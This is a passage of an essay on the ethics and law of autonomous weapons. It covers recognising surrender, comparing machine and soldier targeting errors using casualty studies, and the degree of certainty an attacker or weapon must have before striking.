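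Kevin Jon Heller, in his 2023 law article *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that this makes the task sound harder than it is. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so protection depends on how the soldier acts. The few usual signals are laying down arms, raising the hands and waving a white flag. An attacker who suspects a trick must still hold fire until the other person does something hostile, such as reaching for a weapon. Heller sees no reason why a machine could not spot that movement as well as a soldier could, and a machine can wait longer because it does not fear death. He also argues that perfidy would have died out long ago if people were good at detecting it.

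Heller is right about the law, and his point removes most of the difficulty of inferring intentions. But the weapon must still recognise signs of surrender. A wounded man may be able to raise only one arm, and someone may wave a white shirt from a window that the camera sees at a steep angle. Article 41 also protects people whom an attacker should have recognised as surrendering in the circumstances, so a weapon that detects only textbook gestures will miss some protected people.

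Sparrow considers several ways to keep autonomous weapons from attacking people who have surrendered. Requiring a person's permission for each attack would work, but the weapon would no longer be autonomous. Armies could issue radio beacons that signal surrender, but insurgents would not have them and regular troops could lose them. He prefers to confine the weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise or rarely happens. Tank crews who surrender typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out, and a surrendering submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew comes on deck. The American CAPTOR mine was very unlikely to hit a submarine that had surrendered, because it released its torpedo only at submerged ones.

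Sparrow says pilots in air combat have no widely agreed way to surrender. Heller quotes an ICRC commentary that describes one, waggling the wings while opening the cockpit "if this is possible". A pilot can't open the cockpit of a modern fighter at speed, so the disagreement makes little practical difference. Confinement has a larger drawback, which is that it excludes infantry fighting in towns and jungle, where armies would find many uses for autonomous weapons and where surrender is hardest to recognise.

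The time between launch and impact matters too. A torpedo may run for 40 minutes, and if the target ship surrenders before it hits, the crew that fired has done nothing wrong. Sparrow calls this a tight leash. On a long leash, a weapon searches for targets for days or weeks, and nobody checks whether a particular target has surrendered. If one in 100 of the units it encounters has surrendered, and it fails to detect one surrender in five, about one strike in 500 will hit people who have surrendered. Sparrow thinks a low enough figure might make such a weapon acceptable, but he remains "conflicted" because launching something that might strike a surrendered crew months later still seems wrong to him.

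### The case for matching soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is the best-known advocate of the view that machines could behave better than soldiers. He often cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half thought all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

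Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, summarise Arkin's reasons for optimism. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire and gather more information even if it risks being destroyed. It does not feel hatred, fear or exhaustion. It may have sensors that are better than human eyes and combine information from more sources, and its recordings could expose crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin also thinks machines will avoid the common human error of ignoring evidence that conflicts with expectations.

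That last advantage is doubtful. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of enemy trucks may tend to label any truck as hostile, much as a nervous gunner might. But engineers can measure and adjust the classifier's bias, and Heller cites American and Canadian military studies that found no reliable way to train such biases out of soldiers.

Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels no rage. In a Human Rights Watch example he uses, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch expects that a person would understand the scene but a machine would detect two armed figures. Heller then supposes that the soldier has been awake for 36 hours, fears dying and has recently watched a friend die. He thinks that soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

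On this view, using an autonomous weapon is permissible if it performs as well as a human soldier, and may be obligatory if it performs better. Trabucco and Heller think that banning a weapon that obeyed the law better than soldiers would mean deliberately preferring more deaths to fewer. They also argue that the duty of precaution in Article 57 would oblige a state that had such weapons to use them. Arkin calls their use "a moral requirement" if they would save innocent lives.

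In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that an autonomous weapon would be worth using if it obeyed the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system. He reasons that even if it saved no additional civilians, it would spare soldiers death, trauma and guilt.

The case for parity is strong because a stricter standard can delay the use of weapons that make fewer mistakes than soldiers. If soldiers hit the wrong people in ten of every hundred strikes and a new weapon does so in eight, a rule that allows only one keeps the soldiers in place. Until engineers meet that rule, two more strikes in every hundred hit the wrong people than if the weapon were used. Those people could reasonably object that the higher standard did not benefit them.

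### The case for asking more

Danger partly excuses a soldier's mistakes. A guard at a checkpoint has two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, and a wrong guess may get the guard's whole section killed. A machine in the same place can wait for the car to stop, and at worst the army loses a machine. Riesen accepts this and says we might reasonably require "higher degrees of confidence in combatant identification" from machines, since losing one does no direct moral harm. The argument is weaker when the machine protects people, as a ship's gun does.

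Sparrow's distinction also exposes a flaw in the empirical standard. Soldiers' actual record includes murders and reckless shootings, so a manufacturer that relied on it could count an army's crimes towards the number of innocent people its product is allowed to kill.

According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller hold that autonomous weapons pose no moral dilemma if they put non-combatants at less risk than soldiers would. They also hold that states must make the risk from these weapons as low as available technology allows. This resembles the argument about guided bombs. If a software update would halve a drone's mistakes, a commander has no excuse for leaving it uninstalled, even if the drone already matches soldiers.

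The two demands are more compatible than the debate suggests. Comparing the weapon with careful soldiers can determine whether an army may use it at all, while the duty to reduce risk determines how much more the army must do to improve it. The demands conflict only when a good weapon is ready and a better one is some years off. In that case, it seems right to use the good one wherever the alternative would kill more people, and to keep working on the better one.

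### What is known about human error

Heller collects laboratory evidence that soldiers and police make many mistakes under strain. In a 2012 Dutch experiment, police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot on-screen suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. The experimenters frightened the officers by switching on a cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at them. Under this threat, the officers' error rate almost doubled, and they shot nearly one in five of the surrendering suspects.

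In another study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Soldiers in a third experiment made more mistakes about whom to shoot after 49 minutes of demanding mental work, though Heller gives the increase both as about a third and as more than double. American cadets were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress.

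These experiments show what makes people err more, but they do not measure how often people err in war. Researchers design these tasks to produce mistakes, and a suspect who appears on video for a second gives people less time than many real decisions allow. An army can also reduce some of the causes, such as lack of sleep.

The fullest evidence from real operations comes from Larry Lewis, who analysed them for the Pentagon for a decade and wrote the CNA report. He found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In those cases, the troops hit the people they aimed at, but had mistaken civilians for legitimate targets.

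On 15 May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. Enemy fighters had attacked the soldiers' post every day of the previous week, and the ridge was near a position they had attacked from before. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon on her back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four, aged six to seventeen by CNA's account. They had been cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their scarves. The soldiers had counted four people but there were five casualties, which suggests how poorly they could see.

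In Uruzgan province in February 2010, the Americans had far more time. A drone crew watched vehicles for about three and a half hours before helicopters attacked them, causing 23 civilian casualties. Analysts watching the drone's video had reported children, but the crew did not pass this on to the ground force that decided to attack.

Lewis's figure of one half is a share of casualties. It does not give the share of strikes that were wrongful or the rate of false alarms among everyone the soldiers watched, so nobody can turn it directly into a threshold. Friendly-fire figures have a similar problem. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17 per cent) in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, and Trabucco and Heller give 24 per cent for the 1991 Gulf War. Those shares are high partly because the Iraqi army killed so few Americans.

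The best source for a rate per strike is *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), a *New York Times Magazine* article based on a field investigation in northern Iraq. Between April 2016 and June 2017, the two reporters tried to establish what had happened at all 103 air strike sites in a small town, a suburban district and a crowded part of Mosul, areas the Islamic State had held. They interviewed hundreds of people, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, compared satellite images and gave the coordinates to the American-led coalition.

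One in five of the coalition strikes the reporters identified had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or one in 157. The reporters' rate barely depended on how strictly they attributed strikes to the coalition. Of the 30 strikes that the coalition's own analysts rated as probably theirs, six had killed civilians. When the reporters included every strike within 600 metres of one in the coalition's log, 15 of 65 had killed civilians.

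In about half of the deadly strikes, Khan and Gopal found no discernible Islamic State target nearby. One strike killed most of the al-Odeh family in Qaiyara after an informant reported a mortar under some trees near their house, but somebody had moved it by the time the coalition acted. If one strike in five was deadly and half of those had no target, then roughly one strike in ten hit the wrong place. That is probably the nearest thing to a public figure for a modern air force's share of wrongful engagements. It is rough because a lack of evidence months later does not prove that no fighter was there.

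The difference between one in five and one in 157 also somewhat exaggerates the coalition's error, because the coalition counted strikes across Iraq, many presumably far from houses, while the reporters studied populated places. But the coalition did not routinely send investigators to the ground, and it had told the reporters that it had probably not bombed sites for which it had published the video, so the reporters' figure is more believable for towns. The *Times* later obtained many internal Pentagon documents and visited dozens more sites. Democracy Now! (2021) summarised the findings as bad intelligence, imprecise targeting and little accountability. Azmat Khan, who led that work, told the journalism network GIJN that the one-in-five rate had persisted.

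A weapon that killed civilians in one strike out of twenty would do so a quarter as often as the reporters' baseline and about eight times as often as the coalition's. An army's promise to match human performance therefore means little until the army has investigated its own strikes.

### Trials of people against software

Few public tests have given people and software the same targeting task. The best-known figures come from Project Maven. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures left out false alarms, such as tractors mistaken for tanks. Image recognition has improved a good deal since then, so the gap is now mainly of historical interest.

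In 2021, a US Air Force general described a different failure, in which an experimental program did well on images from one angle and badly on images from another. It was right perhaps a quarter of the time, though its confidence score was around 90 per cent.

Software has outperformed human crews in newer exercises, though on a different task. In 2025 the Air Force ran its DASH series, in which software and human crews planned responses to simulated battle problems, such as which aircraft to send against a threat. In the third exercise, human crews took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were workable. The best software was much faster, and 97 per cent of its options were workable. The Air Force compared the best program with ordinary crews, and the exercise tested how to attack a target rather than whether something was a target.

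Trabucco and Heller's evidence for machines has a similar gap. They cite a security system that detects weapons on people walking through a doorway and identifies the type with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. People at a doorway pass one at a time, at close range and in good light. Even under those conditions, an error rate of about one in twenty would be alarming if the system controlled a gun.

Their main proposal is sounder. They want researchers to list the judgments that each legal rule requires, measure how well soldiers and machines make each one, estimate how far each could improve, and map the situations in which one does better than the other. Faced with a parked civilian truck full of building supplies, a soldier or machine would have to judge that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. A fair test would give soldiers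 and software the same footage for the same length of time and count false alarms as well as missed targets. There seems to be no published test of this kind for recognising surrender, or for telling fighters without uniforms from civilians.

### Which humans, using which weapons

Even a good test would need to specify which soldiers to compare the weapon with, because soldiers' performance can change considerably within one war, as NATO's did in Afghanistan. After an American attack at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, the new commander, Stanley McChrystal, had his forces study normal civilian life in an area before an operation and place snipers in advance, so they would need fewer bombs. NATO forces caused fewer civilian casualties over time, and Lewis found no apparent harm to the missions or the troops. A weapon that matched NATO's soldiers in 2008 could well have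 been worse than its soldiers in 2011.

If each army uses its own soldiers as the baseline, the least disciplined army has the easiest standard to meet. A baseline of well-trained soldiers who follow good procedures would avoid this, and comes close to Sparrow's reasonable expectation standard. But it would be harder to measure, since armies have many records of what their soldiers did and little evidence of what careful soldiers would have done.

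The weapon matters as much as the person using it. A study that Lewis cites found that American drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, although people chose the targets in both cases and the drones had excellent cameras. Lewis blames a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, the kind that hid the children at Uruzgan, and says that faith in the drones' precision had made troops less careful. The finding applied to one period of the war. An autonomous weapon with a third of the drones' incident rate would still have had more than three times the manned aircraft's rate.

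The right comparison is therefore with whatever the commander would otherwise use. An autonomous drone that replaces shelling might do better than gunners who cannot see the people they hit, even if its abilities are quite modest. A drone that replaces an infantry patrol, which can stop and talk to people, needs to be much more capable.

### People and machines together

The alternative to an autonomous weapon is often a person working with similar software. A US bill would use that comparison, exempting unsupervised weapons found to be safer and more reliable than supervised ones. Even some advocates of autonomy assume skilled human operators. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula expects autonomous weapons to improve the ethical use of force when used by experienced operators who know the law well.

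Software checked by a person can be more reliable than either alone if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly marks 100 civilian vehicles as targets. An operator who examines each one independently might catch 90 of these errors, leaving ten wrongful strikes, while one who trusts the screen might catch only five, leaving 95.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, mostly on civilian tasks, and reported in 2024 that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A human supervisor may therefore help less as targeting software improves, and could eventually make results worse. This is a reason to test the supervisor and software together, but it does not show that soldiers given time and independent information would have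 the same problem.

Supervision also requires a radio link. If the enemy jams it, the commander may have to choose between an autonomous drone, unguided artillery and no attack. An autonomous drone that would be unacceptable if a supervised one were available might then be better than the artillery, but the commander still has to justify attacking at all.

Lewis would widen the comparison, because people also control force by planning, gathering intelligence and choosing where to send a weapon. An autonomous drone that a careful staff sends to a well-studied area might perform better than a supervised drone that a hurried staff sends anywhere. On his approach, testers should measure the whole process that leads to a strike.

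### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

A lower error rate can still lead to more wrongful strikes. Suppose soldiers carry out 200 strikes a month and one in ten hits a protected person or object, making 20 wrongful strikes. A new weapon errs half as often, so 200 strikes would produce ten. But because it is cheap and puts no pilots at risk, the army uses it 600 times a month, which produces 30 wrongful strikes, 10 more than before. Halving the error rate reduces wrongful strikes only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

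The weapon's speed does extra harm only if it leads commanders to attack things they would otherwise have left alone. If an army is going to destroy the same 1,000 vehicles either way, soldiers would need about 1,111 strikes, 111 of them wrongful, and the weapon would need about 1,053, 53 of them wrongful.

In practice the target list often grows, as it did when accurate bombs made it possible to strike buildings in the middle of cities. The additional targets also tend to be less important and less certain, like the names that Lavender reportedly added on days when the army lowered its threshold. If 8 per cent of the extra 400 strikes went wrong instead of 5, the monthly total of mistaken strikes would be 42. A defender could reply that the weapon also destroyed about three times as many lawful targets, which might shorten the war. That may be true, but the defence would then rest on military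 results and no longer on the weapon being as careful as a soldier.

Heller accepts the related worry that weapons which reduce casualties make it easier for democratic governments to go to war. He calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Riesen makes the same reply and says the size of the effect is an empirical matter. Both are right that the problem is not new, but a government still has to include the extra strikes when it estimates how many people a weapon will kill.

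A commander choosing how to carry out one necessary attack can reasonably compare error rates per strike, but a government deciding whether to buy 50,000 drones has to estimate total errors, because having the drones may lead to more strikes. It could limit the extra strikes by allowing the drones to attack only targets that would have justified sending soldiers, but after a year of using drones, its officers might no longer agree on which targets those were.

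## How certain an attacker must be before striking

An error rate summarizes many past strikes. Before each new strike, someone has to judge whether the evidence about that target is good enough, and an army that lets a weapon choose its targets has to decide in advance what counts as good enough. The law of war has a rule for cases of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

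Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 adds a similar presumption for houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Neither article specifies how much doubt counts. If any doubt at all counted, soldiers could hardly ever fire, because there is nearly always some chance that a man in uniform is a medic or that an army truck is carrying refugees.

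In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) trace the gap to the conference that drafted the Protocol. Some delegates wanted a sharper rule that soldiers could understand. Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption should last until there were reasonable grounds to think a person was about to commit a hostile act, but the conference rejected this and left the degree of doubt open. Other delegates wanted an exception for buildings near the front, arguing that soldiers would ignore a rule that put them in danger, but the final text doesn't include one.

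Governments and experts have since described the required certainty only in qualitative terms. The British military manual presumes that a person is a civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The ICRC's 2009 guidance makes the standard depend on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare defines the relevant doubt as the amount that would make a reasonable attacker hold fire, which is nearly circular because it does not specify how sure a reasonable attacker would need to be.

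The Pentagon's 2016 law of war manual denied that customary law presumes people or objects to be civilian, but it forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". A July 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Doubt is most common where fighters wear no uniform and civilians carry guns for their own safety. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Wood argues that attackers in such wars must often hold fire until a person does something hostile, and that a cautious program would do the same. Such a program would miss some lawful targets, since a lookout with a mobile phone looks much like anyone else with one.

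### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

When American troops went into Afghanistan and Iraq, their rules required "positive identification", defined as a "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". Schmitt and Schauss dislike the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed level of proof, while the level the law requires varies with the situation.

In May 2013 the Obama administration adopted a stricter standard for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. It required near certainty about the target and near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The second requirement went well beyond the law, which permits some expected harm to bystanders. Because the standard was a policy, later presidents could change it. The first Trump administration loosened the rules in 2017, the Biden administration tightened them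 in 2022, and Hegseth reportedly relaxed them again in 2025. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a wider movement among military lawyers who are preparing for large-scale war and want fewer policy limits on top of the law.

Neither phrase is defined as a probability. One officer may feel reasonably certain at 70 per cent and another only at 95. Feeling certain is also a poor guide to being right. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white car around Kabul for eight hours, and commanders concluded that it carried a bomb. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the driver worked for an aid organisation.

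States have several reasons to avoid stating the required certainty as a percentage. Officers rarely have the statistics to calculate one. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) report in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that governments in the international talks on autonomous weapons tend to say that how much a user must know and foresee depends on the context. That is true, but it also suits governments. Vestner (2024) points out in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation through the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that vague law leaves armies room for manoeuvre. A published figure would also let outsiders work out how many wrongful strikes a government had accepted in advance.

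A vague standard such as "reasonable" is hard to keep in software, because a programmer has to specify a threshold. Vestner argues that armed forces will have to choose the exact level of certainty that counts as an absence of doubt. He gives 80 per cent as an example and sets a floor of 50 per cent, since below that a target is more likely to be protected than lawful. He expects such figures to influence human decisions too, as officers get used to them. If officers' accounts of the Lavender targeting system are accurate, the Israeli army has already set such a threshold and lowered it on days when it was short of targets.

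### A threshold from costs and benefits

The simplest way to choose a figure is to compare what a correct strike gains with what a wrongful one costs. Let *V* be the value of striking a lawful target, *H* the harm of striking a protected person, and *p* the probability that the target is lawful. Holding fire counts as zero. A strike then has an expected value of *pV* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. Rearranged, the rule is to strike only if

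*p* > *H* / (*H* + *V*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm of a wrongful strike (*H*) to the value of a correct one (*V*). If *H* is nine times *V*, the threshold is 9/10, or 90 per cent. If *H* is 99 times *V*, the threshold is 99/100.

| Harm of a wrongful strike, compared with the value of a correct one | Certainty required |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 9 times | 90% |
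| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |
| 999 times | 99.9% |

The table can also be used in reverse, to find the moral weighting that a threshold implies. An army that programs in Vestner's 80 per cent is treating a civilian's death as only four times as bad as an enemy fighter's death is good. Officers who would never state that ratio may still accept the percentage, which is a good reason to do the conversion.

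*V* has to be the value of striking now rather than later. Suppose a drone could circle for ten more minutes, settle the doubt, and still secure nine-tenths of the benefit. Striking at once then adds only a tenth of the benefit, so if *H* is nine times the full benefit, the threshold rises from 90 to about 99 per cent. Expected harm to bystanders also raises the threshold. If that harm is *C*, the threshold becomes (*H* + *C*) / (*H* + *V*). With *H* = 9*V* and *C* equal to half of *V*, that is 95 per cent, and once *C* reaches *V* no degree of certainty is enough.

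Schmitt and Schauss propose a fuller version of the same comparison. They break the chance of success into three parts: that the attacker has identified the target correctly, that the weapon will destroy it, and that destroying it will have the effect the attacker wants. The last can be low, for example if insurgents would replace a dead commander within a day. If the chance of the desired effect is one in two, a 90 per cent threshold rises to about 95. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can put an exact value on the effects of an attack. This is sensible advice for a commander, but whoever sets a weapon's firing score has to enter some value for them.

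The certainty required before a strike can change between day and night. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it comes across 100 armoured vehicles and ten buses, it will strike 99 of the vehicles and one bus, so 99 per cent of its strikes will be correct. By day the bus may be full of children. If that makes a wrongful strike 999 times as bad as a correct one is good, 99.9 per cent of strikes must be correct, and the drone falls short. At night the bus is probably empty, so the ratio might be nine, and the drone would easily meet the resulting threshold of 90 per cent. Trumbull suggests flying it only at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from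 schools, which would also reduce the number of buses it sees.

### Rights that resist weighing

When many lives are at stake, the formula has the ugly consequence that it can permit soldiers to kill someone who is probably innocent. Suppose soldiers think a man in a market may be about to set off a bomb that would kill ten people. If every life counts equally, *V* is ten lives and *H* is one, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The formula would let the soldiers shoot him even if he were ten times as likely to be a shopper as a bomber.

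Adil Haque, an American law professor, rejects what he calls the Balancing Approach because of implications like these. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque 2012) argues that soldiers may not intentionally kill someone unless they reasonably believe that person is a combatant, whatever the benefit. Above that minimum, the certainty they need rises quickly as the harm from holding fire falls, because in his view killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop a dangerous person from killing.

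Schmitt and Schauss summarise how Haque's levels of certainty would apply to a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men are threatening nobody, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before striking, which is the highest level. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, reasonable confidence is enough. Reasonable belief, the lowest level, is enough only if they are about to attack a substantially larger number. Even reasonable belief requires evidence that clearly outweighs the opposing evidence and is solid enough to justify forming a belief at all.

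Haque does not give his levels as percentages, but even the lowest must be well above 50 per cent, and the shooting in the market would not meet it. Some other writers would accept less certainty. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, the civil courts' test of whether something is more likely than not. It also argues that requiring more certainty because killing is worse than letting die would count that consideration twice. Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss also describe, borrows from American search-and-seizure law. He would require only reasonable suspicion before an attack on ordinary military equipment, and a preponderance of the evidence before an attack on a civilian who seems to be taking part in the fighting. A preponderance is hard to accept as the only test for killing people, because if soldiers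 were always just 51 per cent certain when they fired, nearly half of those they killed would be civilians.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Sparing Civilians* (2015) that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent. He names no percentage, but his view implies that *H* rises with the attacker's doubt. Suppose the harm of a wrongful killing is 9*V* when the killer had almost no reason for doubt and 12*V* when there was a one-in-ten chance of a mistake. At 90 per cent certainty, the expected gain is 0.9*V* and the expected harm is 1.2*V*, so 90 per cent is no longer enough.

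One could build much of this into the formula by choosing a large *H* and setting a floor. The two approaches would then agree about most strikes on parked trucks and sleeping conscripts, and disagree mainly in emergencies. But Haque's floor concerns what the attacker believes, and an autonomous weapon has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. The commander who launches it must therefore hold the belief about people nobody has yet seen. That belief can be reasonable for a submarine trap in a closed military zone, but in a town it would require good evidence about who will be in the street.

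### Wood's case of the command centre

Wood rejects the common criticism that an autonomous weapon must break the rule of distinction if it sometimes targets civilians, because the rule governs how people use weapons. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, yet nobody thinks that makes every bomb unlawful. The law also allows attacks that the attacker fully expects to kill some civilians, as long as the harm is not excessive.

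His main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work there alongside the soldiers, and there is an office building next door. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside and might harm the neighbours, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will kill the soldiers but is likely to shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

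Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be lawful too. Many people would say that only the drone breaches distinction, because it targets the cleaners while the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that the commander has directed both weapons at the command centre, and that the drone cannot itself commit a breach because it is not an agent and carries out a process, as a guided missile does. He concludes that the duty to minimise civilian harm makes choosing the bomb over the drone unlawful.

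Wood is surely right that the commander should send the drone, since every civilian it is expected to kill would probably have died in the explosion. The example proves less about drones that search for targets on their own. If thirty soldiers work in the building, four mistaken killings are about 12 per cent of the drone's victims, and Wood can tolerate that share only because the building itself is a target worth many civilian deaths. A drone that searches a whole district for armed men has no such building as its target. Its attack consists of the individual shootings, so the doubt about each person matters again. Lawyers disagree about this point. According to Bruun and colleagues, some think the "specific military objective" at which the law requires an attacker to aim can be a class of targets, such as enemy tanks, while others think that for an autonomous weapon it must be one particular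 target.

### One strike or a hundred

Wood applies the question of certainty to the whole attack rather than to each shot, and an army that buys thousands of weapons has to apply it to a whole policy. If a commander approves 100 strikes, each with a 95 per cent chance of hitting a lawful target, the expected number of wrongful strikes is five, and the chance that all 100 are correct is about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent certainty, the expected number falls to one, but it would still be about 130 in a campaign as large as the American one in Iran.

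The commander can therefore reasonably believe of each target that it is lawful and still be almost sure that some are not, just as an author can believe every sentence in a book and still expect it to contain a mistake. If only total benefits and harms matter, and they simply add up across strikes, then 100 strikes that are each worth the risk are also worth it together. But they may not simply add up. Destroying a tenth fuel truck may stop an advance, while destroying a hundredth may achieve nothing. Harm can also grow faster than the number of mistakes, as it would if the five mistaken strikes destroyed a town's only five ambulances.

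A limit on the average also permits strikes that a limit on each strike would forbid. Suppose 80 strikes each have a 99 per cent chance of being correct and another 20 each have a 79 per cent chance. The average is 95 per cent, yet in each of those 20 the attacker runs a 21 per cent risk of killing a protected person. Telling that person's family that the campaign as a whole met its standard would not answer their complaint. An army needs both a minimum certainty for each strike and a ceiling on the expected total of wrongful strikes, because neither can replace the other.

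### Simpson and Müller's tolerance level

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, try to show that a policy with some expected wrongful deaths can still respect rights. Like Haque, they deny that greater benefits to others are enough to justify killing someone who has not forfeited the right to life. But they follow the philosopher Judith Thomson in distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who permissibly diverts a runaway trolley from five workers onto one infringes that worker's right without violating it. On their account, a killing in war is unjust only if it violates the victim's right. A weapon could therefore kill a civilian without anyone acting unjustly, provided that the risk it imposed was permissible.

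One way to decide which risks are permissible is to borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system ought to have. A bridge might have to last 100 years, carry vehicles of up to five tons, and withstand temperatures from −20 to +50°C and an earthquake of magnitude 5. Whoever sets these figures weighs the cost of a stronger bridge against the bridge's value, the expected cost of failure, and who would suffer from it. If rain expected once in 300 years sweeps away a bridge built to this standard, the deaths are tragic, but on this view the builders did what morality required.

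We can often tell from one collapse whether a bridge was properly built, but we learn much less about a drug from a single failure. Suppose the tolerance level for hallucinations caused by mefloquine, a malaria drug, is one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient would not show whether the drug exceeded that level, so we would need the records of many patients. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons may be like the drug, and give the purely illustrative example of a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They also use the tolerance level to decide who deserves blame, though whether it can settle that is a separate question.

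Simpson and Müller acknowledge a weakness in the bridge analogy. People who cross a bridge choose to do so and benefit from it, but civilians under a drone have not agreed to the risk, and the drone makes the other side's soldiers safer. Simpson and Müller compare this to a *Wind in the Willows* world in which only Toads own cars while Rats, Moles and Badgers walk. If autonomous weapons shift risk in this way, it seems that the tolerance level should be so strict that no wrongful killing is acceptable.

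Their answer depends on the baseline. Civilians in a war already run a risk of wrongful death from human soldiers, which they call *r1*. If the risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons, *r2*, is lower, the civilians are better off. Similarly, villagers below a new dam face the new danger that it will burst, but they are better off if the river was more likely to drown them before the dam was built. This reasoning supports the two conditions mentioned earlier, that *r2* must be lower than *r1* and as low as is technologically feasible. They treat both conditions as necessary but do not claim that the two together are sufficient. They concede, for example, that such weapons might make governments too ready to go to war.

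They also hold that lowering the average risk is not enough, because a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it. They consider a population of 20 million in which 40 people would otherwise die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 deaths. Another leaves 11 deaths but makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. They find the second policy objectionable although it saves more lives. They argue that autonomous weapons avoid this objection because the weapons would make both civilians and soldiers safer, even if soldiers gained more.

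That may be false for some civilians. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 20 of a district's 10,000 civilians, roughly at random, which gives each a risk of one in 500. An autonomous weapon that mistakes water tankers for launchers, as in the earlier example, would kill only ten, but all of them would be among the district's 100 tanker drivers. The average risk halves, while the drivers' risk rises fiftyfold, to one in ten. By Simpson and Müller's principle, the weapon is then impermissible unless someone fixes the classifier or keeps the weapon away from tankers. Their first condition has to hold for each group of civilians, a much more demanding test than an overall comparison with soldiers.

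Simpson and Müller's second condition is also unclear about whether cost may limit efforts to make a weapon more reliable. Engineers may stop strengthening a bridge when the money would do more good elsewhere. If armies may reason the same way, they can cite expense as a reason not to do more, as some did when they saved guided bombs for more important targets. But if cost doesn't count, hardly any weapon would ever be ready, since another year's work would usually reduce its errors a little further. The phrase "reasonable precautions" suggests that Simpson and Müller think cost does count, but they do not say how much.

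They also consider two complaints that lower risk would not answer, that being killed by a robot is especially horrifying and that it is disrespectful. They expect both reactions to fade as people get used to robots, as shoppers got used to self-checkout tills. This is a prediction about attitudes, so it will not satisfy people who think such killing is wrong in itself.

### Who may set the acceptable risk

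Simpson and Müller want governments to license autonomous weapons after thorough testing, the way they license medicines. But a medicines regulator works for the people who will take the medicine, while a defence ministry that licenses a drone for use abroad would decide how much risk is acceptable for people who cannot vote its government out.

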